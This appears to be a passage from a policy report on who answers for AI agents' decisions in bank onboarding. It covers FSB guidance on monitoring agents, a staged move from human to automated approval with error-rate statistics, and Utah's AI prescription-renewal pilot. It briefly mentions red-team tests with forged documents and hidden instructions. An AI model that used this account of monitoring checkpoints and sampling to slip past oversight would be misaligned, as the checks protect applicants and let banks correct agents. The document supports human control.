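A contract can shift the cost of an error between the bank and its supplier. If a faulty update causes 400 wrongful refusals and each costs the bank £200 to review and compensate, the total is £80,000. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at £50,000, the bank bears the other £30,000. Even with an unlimited indemnity, the bank would still have to find the 400 people and explain what happened.

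The applicant will rarely have a claim against the model's developer. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, such as those from a refused account. However, if a supplier's score effectively settles the outcome, the supplier may itself be making an automated decision about the applicant under the SCHUFA judgment.

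The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (consultation draft, June 2026) recommends contracts that give the bank rights to monitor, audit and obtain information. The FSB also warns that suppliers may change the underlying model without adequate notice. An onboarding bank should therefore ask for notice before each update and for help explaining a decision within the eight weeks it has to answer a complaint. If the supplier won't provide enough information, the FSB suggests extra testing, closer human oversight or limiting the product to low-risk uses, though it calls these substitutes "sub-optimal".

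Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent belongs to a customer. Mathur reports that Ramesh Lakshminarayanan, chief information officer of India's HDFC Bank, expects responsibility to "finally come back to the bank" even when a customer has authorised an agent that does something unexpected. Sameer Shetty of Axis Bank was less certain. He said that banks are responsible for their own AI systems, but that it is less clear how they should manage agents acting on a customer's instructions with the customer's credentials.

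### The FSB on monitoring agents in real time

The FSB's consultation draft offers a voluntary "menu" of 12 practices. It says that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as firms use more agents, since one agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. Software may have to do much of the monitoring, but the draft says that firms and individuals still "retain ultimate accountability".

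Firms can still use human approval, because a person who cannot follow every step of 1,000 applications can approve 20 refusals. The FSB recommends approval at selected checkpoints, such as high-risk actions and payments above a set value. It also advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends and those who constantly override it. Staff who monitor an agent after launch should not have helped to design it, and the firm should keep a table of who is responsible at each stage.

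GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* is one of more than 120 published responses listed in the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026). It would shift human accountability to designing the rules, governing how software encodes them and handling the cases that software refers to people. A separate layer of software would decide whether each regulated action may go ahead, and record the authority, facts and policy version behind the decision. The FSB's draft already has an example of people approving rules instead of cases. At one bank, an agent proposes fraud-detection rules, and the fraud team approves each one before the bank uses it.

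This is one respondent's view, and GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, discloses a commercial interest. The company's prototype implements parts of the design, and she is the named inventor on a pending patent application covering aspects of it. Her accompanying paper reports no results comparing it with other approaches. The response also credits the FSB with finding that real-time review of outputs is ineffective, but the FSB's draft says only that real-time monitoring is impractical at scale, which leaves room for reviewing selected actions.

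The proposal assigns responsibility for errors that a case-by-case reviewer can't fix. Whoever designed the rule answers for it if 60 points is the wrong threshold, and whoever checked the encoding answers if the software refuses people at 50 points by mistake. But Brandt's refusal could pass through all three places without anyone noticing a problem, because the rule was reasonable, the software applied it correctly and nothing triggered a referral. The error was in a fact the agent had supplied. Sprung's paper requires the bank to validate facts that come from a model and to record their origin, so the bank also needs somebody who answers for those facts.

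The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version, published on 15 October 2026. It now says that more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan Chase had told the consultation that some controls may resemble those for employees, but that firms should focus on being able to trace and supervise what agents do. The deletion is sensible because the comparison suggests that an agent can answer for its own work. A firm can switch an agent off, but it cannot question it about its motives or hold it to a promise to do better.

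### The case for a person who decides

The person who answers for a rule can seem remote to someone it harms. The head of onboarding signed off on an error rate and never read Brandt's file. An officer who decides his case has to look at his circumstances and be ready to defend her decision. She can also notice circumstances the rule doesn't cover, such as a stall that takes only cards.

Dividing responsibility among several roles also creates what the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the "problem of many hands". One person wrote the scoring rule, another encoded it, a third tested the agent and a fourth accepted the error rate. Each may have done a reasonable job, and each can blame the others. If one person had made the decision, Brandt would at least know whose judgement he was challenging.

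Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complains that the FSB's draft does not settle which person answers for a harmful outcome, to whom, and how. It wants a named senior owner for every high-risk use. That person could not pass accountability to a vendor and would remain accountable even if the bank could not explain a particular decision. For agents that handle customers' money or make legally significant decisions about consumers, Better Markets proposes a strong presumption against full autonomy, which the firm would have to justify in writing. Human involvement would become the normal arrangement but would not be required in every case.

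In its *Response to Consultation*, the European campaign group Finance Watch makes a more fundamental objection. It argues that financial regulation requires a cause for each individual decision, while AI finds correlations across many cases. It concludes that opaque AI conflicts with accountability and that voluntary practices will not be enough. The objection works against opaque models, but less well against a fixed rule, which gives a definite reason for each refusal. It also weakens the case for requiring human approval of an opaque model's actions, since Finance Watch says that people can hardly intervene in outputs they cannot analyse.

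The arguments for a human decision-maker hold only if that person actually makes the decision. Marsh approved a refusal that the agent had prepared using a guessed fact, so Brandt gained little from her involvement. An officer who reads his application, asks how his customers pay and writes her own reasons would give him the benefits of a human decision. A review after the refusal could do the same, but only for people who complain, and many never will. The bank should therefore have an officer decide refusals that rest on judgement before the letter goes out. For refusals based on a plain fact, such as being under the minimum age, an easy way to correct a mistake in it is enough.

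Human decisions matter even more for dismissing sanctions matches, since the outsiders whom an error harms cannot complain.

### Roles at the invented bank

Each role in the table needs one named holder and a deputy. Some people may hold two roles, but the complaints reviewer and the auditor should not have worked on the decisions they examine. The records should connect these people to the agent's actions. JPMorgan Chase suggests that records show which person, software service or other agent invoked, approved, configured or supervised an agent.

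| Role | What this person does | What this person answers for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager for retail banking | Accepts the remaining risk and approves which actions run straight-through | To the regulator, for reasonable steps in both modes | Statement of responsibilities, signed decisions, reports received and her responses |
| Head of onboarding | Approves the rules and limits, and restarts openings after a stop | Whether the 60-point rule and the £500 limit are sensible | Signed rule versions with test results |
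| Policy engine owner | Turns the approved rules into software | Whether the software does what the signed rule says | Test cases and the version running on each server |
| Agent owner | Controls the agent's version, instructions and access | Whether facts such as "cash-intensive business" are reliable enough to use | Error rate for each field and results of repeated runs |
| Approving officer (Jane Marsh) | Decides gated cases and referrals | Her own decisions, if she had the knowledge, time and power to refuse | Saved screen and written reasons |
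| Review team manager | Sets workloads and runs the planted-error tests | Whether officers can do a proper check | Catch rates and files per officer |
| Supplier manager | Negotiates contracts and handles notices of model changes | Whether the bank knows what it has bought | Contracts, notices and the bank's own tests |
| Money laundering reporting officer | Decides whether to report a suspicion | Reports sent, and internal reports not passed on | Reasons for each decision |
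| Complaints reviewer | Reopens the case and can reverse it | To Brandt, for an accurate explanation and a remedy | Reply, new decision and corrected record |
| Internal auditor | Tests whether the other controls work | An independent and honest assessment | Audit reports and the bank's follow-up |

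## Moving an action from human approval to automated approval, and back

A bank that has just built an onboarding agent does not know how often the agent is wrong. The senior manager who signs the decision to let software approve account openings needs evidence from the bank's own files, and the bank can collect it in stages, each putting slightly more at risk. IMDA also recommends rolling agents out gradually and monitoring them afterwards. This section uses the 800 routine openings at the invented bank's London branch as its example, again with illustrative figures. From July 2027, the EU's AML Regulation will probably require the Frankfurt branch to stop at the second stage.

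### Five stages

| Stage | What happens to routine openings | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parallel decisions | The agent makes proposals that nobody acts on, while officers decide every case without seeing them | An independent reviewer has settled the disagreements and checked a sample of the agreements |
| 2. Approved proposals | Officers see each proposal and approve or stop it | The error rate is below the target in every risk group, and the policy engine has blocked every forbidden test request |
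| 3. Capped share | Software approves 80 a day, chosen at random, and officers approve the other 720 | Rechecks find no more errors among the 80 than among the 720, and staff have practised stopping and reversing openings |
| 4. Rising cap | Software approves 200 a day, then 400, then all 800 | The same evidence again at each step |
| 5. Sampling | Software approves all 800, and staff recheck 5% | No later stage exists, so the rechecks continue |

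The agent cannot influence the officers in the first stage, so that stage gives the cleanest comparison between the agent's decisions and theirs. In the second stage, a high approval rate may mean only that officers have stopped reading. Some staff must therefore recheck a sample of files against the source documents, without seeing the agent's proposal or the officer's decision.

The random choice in the third stage also matters because, if the bank gave software the 80 easiest files, good results would reveal little about the other 720.

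The bank should write down the target for each stage before the stage begins. Otherwise, a manager with a launch date approaching will find it easy to decide that the results are good enough.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose staff recheck *n* randomly chosen cases and find no errors. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

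The table applies this to a daily sample of 40 cases, which is 5% of 800. The first row uses the break-even error rate for a routine account, the rate above which a human check would be worth its cost.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Working time at 40 a day | Clean cases if checkers find only 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79% | 378 | 10 days | About 630 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 15 days | About 1,000 |
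| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 days | About 5,000 |

The figures in the last column are larger because a checker who misses 40% of errors will report an error rate of 0.3% when the true rate is 0.5%. The bank needs to plant errors to estimate the share that a checker misses.

The bank could still rule out a 0.5% error rate with one error in about 950 cases or two in about 1,260, provided it chose the number of cases in advance. It must not restart the count after each failure, because an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing the 598-case test by luck, and a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

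Good agents can also fail this test. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% would get through 598 cases without an error only about 30% of the time. The agent assumed in the cost calculation has an error rate of 0.5%, which is below the 0.79% break-even, but the bank would need to check about 5,000 cases for a good chance of proving it. That would take 125 days at 40 sampled cases a day. Officers in the second stage see about 5,000 routine files in roughly a week, which is a reason to review them carefully then instead of hurrying to the third stage.

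These calculations depend on the sampled cases resembling future ones. Fifteen clean days in June are weak evidence about September, when thousands of foreign students may apply with documents the agent has rarely seen.

### Sampling each risk group separately

Suppose ten of the 800 daily applicants hold a new type of identity card. A 5% sample will include about one of them every two days, or eight in a little over three weeks. Eight clean cases are compatible with a true error rate as high as 31%. In that time, the bank could have collected more than 598 clean cases overall and concluded that its routine openings were safe.

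Each group in which the agent might behave differently, such as each document type or kind of income, should have its own target. If staff check all ten new cards every day, they will reach 598 checks in 60 days. Until then, officers can keep approving those ten openings while software approves the rest. Software outside the agent should pick the sample at random, because a sample based on the agent's confidence would leave out the errors it makes confidently.

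### Agreement with officers does not mean the agent is right

Banks often test an agent against their officers' past decisions, since those are easy to obtain. Suppose the agent agrees with the officers on 99% of files, and the officers were wrong on 4%. The agent's error rate is then between 3% and 5%, not 1%. An agent that learned from those decisions may also have learned the officers' prejudices, which a high agreement rate would not reveal.

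Independent rechecks from the source documents give a better standard of correctness. For accounts the bank opened, later events such as a fraud report also help, but they may take months to arrive, so a 15-day trial will miss them.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

A Utah pilot is a public example of staged release in medicine. Launched in January 2026, it uses an AI agent from the company Doctronic to handle renewals of existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label. The agent looks up her prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health, then recommends a renewal or refers her to a doctor. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

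The signed contract sets out the stages (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). For the first 250 patients, Utah-licensed doctors review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

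Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* both describe a stricter first stage, with a threshold of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The signed contract contains no such rule, although the state may amend the safety plan in writing. If doctors found no errors in 250 cases, they could rule out an error rate above about 1.2%. But the contract's drug list covers at least nine classes, so 250 patients spread evenly would give about 28 per class, and finding no errors in 28 cases would be compatible with an error rate of 10%.

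The contract also sets no pass mark for the measures Doctronic must report: the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree and how often a prescription reaches the pharmacy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what result would stop the pilot from advancing.

#### What the doctors found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors considered 69% of the AI's referrals to a doctor justified and 31% too cautious.

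These figures measure agreement, and the procedure made agreement more likely. The doctors work with Doctronic, and they reviewed an existing recommendation using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might never learn of it. The reported second review covered only the disagreements, so it could raise the agreement figure but not lower it. The state has since begun an independent review.

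Even at face value, the results do not clearly support removing the doctor. Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend about 72 renewals, and the first doctor would have held back six or seven of them. After the second review, about two would still lack any doctor's support. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those two are. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic's analyses placed the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

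#### Who answers for a wrong renewal

A patient harmed by a wrong renewal can still sue, because the contract preserves her legal remedies and makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring and operating the system. A commentator quoted by Drug Topics (2026) said the company had acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable. He added that a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber in later phases, when the AI decides independently.

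The state's licensing division has promised not to act against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI, if she had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Such a renewal will be a straight-through action, in the sense used for bank accounts, but will carry the name of a doctor who may never have read it. Michelle Mello of Stanford, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), called the contract murky about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. That criticism is fair, because a patient's right to sue does not settle what they would have to prove.

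#### Objections, and the pilot so far

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The American College of Physicians objected to renewing any prescription without a doctor's review at the time, because a refill request can be when someone notices that a patient is getting worse. Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received.

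The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks. This addresses the concern about current patients but not the objection to the later phases. In a May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the AI should be required to have access to the patient's existing health record. That requirement would address one weakness of the agreement figures.

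Fierce Healthcare reports that the state later set up a working group with the board, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state dropped two drugs from the list. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), doctors still had to approve every renewal in October before it reached a pharmacy. Nine months after the launch, the pilot had therefore produced no evidence about renewals that take effect without a doctor's prior approval.

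Utah's newer pilots use similar stages with some improvements. Nolla Health's AI prescribes eight acne creams and gels. Doctors review its prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly for the next 400. After that, they review at least 10% every month. A doctor chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic-floor therapy, need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. A bank should copy this requirement so that reaching a set number of cases never changes the mode of approval by itself.

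### Events that end automated approval

| Event | How the bank notices it | What returns to officers |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier's notice, and a daily run of old test files | All openings, until the new version passes the second stage |
| Changed rule, instruction or tool | A change log that the policy engine checks | Openings that the change can affect |
| Drift in the case mix | Weekly counts for each risk group | The group that is growing |
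| Incident | A complaint, fraud report or audit finding | Every type of file that the same fault could reach |
| Missed error target | Too many errors in the daily sample | The groups with the errors, or all openings if the errors are spread out |

A new model version matters even if the supplier calls it an improvement. Han found that a provider's updates can prevent a firm from recreating past decisions even when the firm has changed nothing, and concludes that a firm should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the stored evidence materially changes. The same applies to deliberate adjustments. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found some referrals too cautious. The 91% agreement rate applies only to the untuned version, so a less cautious version would need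 new evidence.

Returning every opening to officers each time someone corrects a spelling in the agent's instructions would be excessive. But IMDA warns that small changes can have outsized effects, especially in complex systems, so someone other than the person who made the change should decide how far its effects reach. Running the changed agent on several hundred stored files and comparing the old and new decisions can help them decide.

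Drift can push the error rate over the limit even when the agent has not changed. In the earlier cost example, 100 of the 800 routine files had unfamiliar payslips and a much higher error rate than the rest. If the number of such files rises to 200, the average error rate goes from 0.5% to 0.8%, just above break-even. The bank can predict this increase by counting the files with unfamiliar payslips, before staff find any additional errors.

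For the error target, the bank needs a limit that it will rarely exceed by chance. At a true error rate of 0.5%, checkers who miss nothing would find an average of three errors in 600 cases, and would find seven or more only about 3% of the time. If the rate had risen to 2%, they would find seven or more about 95% of the time. Because collecting 600 cases takes 15 days, the bank should suspend automated approval immediately after a single serious error, such as an account for a sanctioned person.

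### Taking the work back with fewer officers

Reviewing 800 routine files a day at twelve minutes each takes 160 hours, the work of 27 officers. If the bank has cut its team to the seven who handle the complex files, it cannot carry out a policy of "return to human approval". Sending everything to those seven would leave them too little time to check any file properly.

The bank can often withdraw automated approval for only the affected files. If the fault concerns one type of identity card and 40 applicants a day hold it, reviewing their files takes eight hours a day, which two officers can provide. This works only if the bank has recorded document types well enough to pick those files out. The bank might also return to the previous model version, provided the supplier still offers it and the rules and tools have not changed since that version passed.

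If the fault could affect every file, most applications have to wait. Three reserve officers could review 90 routine files a day, and the software should hold the other 710 and tell the applicants about the delay. After five days, about 3,550 people would be waiting. A bank that could not accept that backlog should have more reserve officers, perhaps trained staff in other departments, before it raises the cap in the fourth stage. It should also rehearse the withdrawal of automated approval on a working day, since its list of reserve officers may include people who have left.

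Staff held in reserve to resume approvals may also have lost the skill they need. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall, but a drop within about three months is worrying.

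Casner, Geven and colleagues had earlier tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). After years of automation, the pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising a failed instrument. An onboarding officer's work consists almost entirely of mental tasks. An officer who never sees ordinary payslips may also become worse at recognising an odd one.

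IMDA treats this loss of "tradecraft" as a threat to business continuity. The bank can counter it by having officers decide the 40 files in the daily sample without seeing the agent's proposals. Each of the seven officers would then decide about six routine files a day. The work takes eight hours in total, which the bank has to spend on sampling anyway, and it continues the independent comparison that the first stage began with.

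### Rare cases and deliberate attacks

This method provides little evidence about rare cases, which may be the ones that matter most. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is on a sanctions list. A sample of 2,995 cases has a 74% chance of containing no such applicant, so the agent may get a clean result without being tested on one.

Attackers are a harder problem because they choose their cases. A fraud ring that finds a forged payslip the agent accepts will keep submitting it, so the error rate in last month's sample does not limit how often that forgery succeeds. In Utah's pilot, no serious incidents had come to the state's attention after three months, but an outside team hired to attack the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The state's office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled drugs.

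A bank should therefore supplement random sampling with attack tests that use forged documents, hidden instructions and the names of sanctioned people, and repeat these tests after every change to the model or its tools. The tests can reveal weaknesses, but the bank can't use them to estimate an error rate because nobody knows which attacks will come or how often. The bank also needs value limits and caps on similar applications to contain the damage from weaknesses the tests miss.

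The objection does not by itself favour human approval, because officers also see few real attacks, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command when one appeared. The bank should test officers with the same forged files it gives the agent and compare the results. No number of clean ordinary files should be enough to move the dismissal of sanctions matches out of human approval, because one error can be very serious and there are hardly any real cases to learn from.
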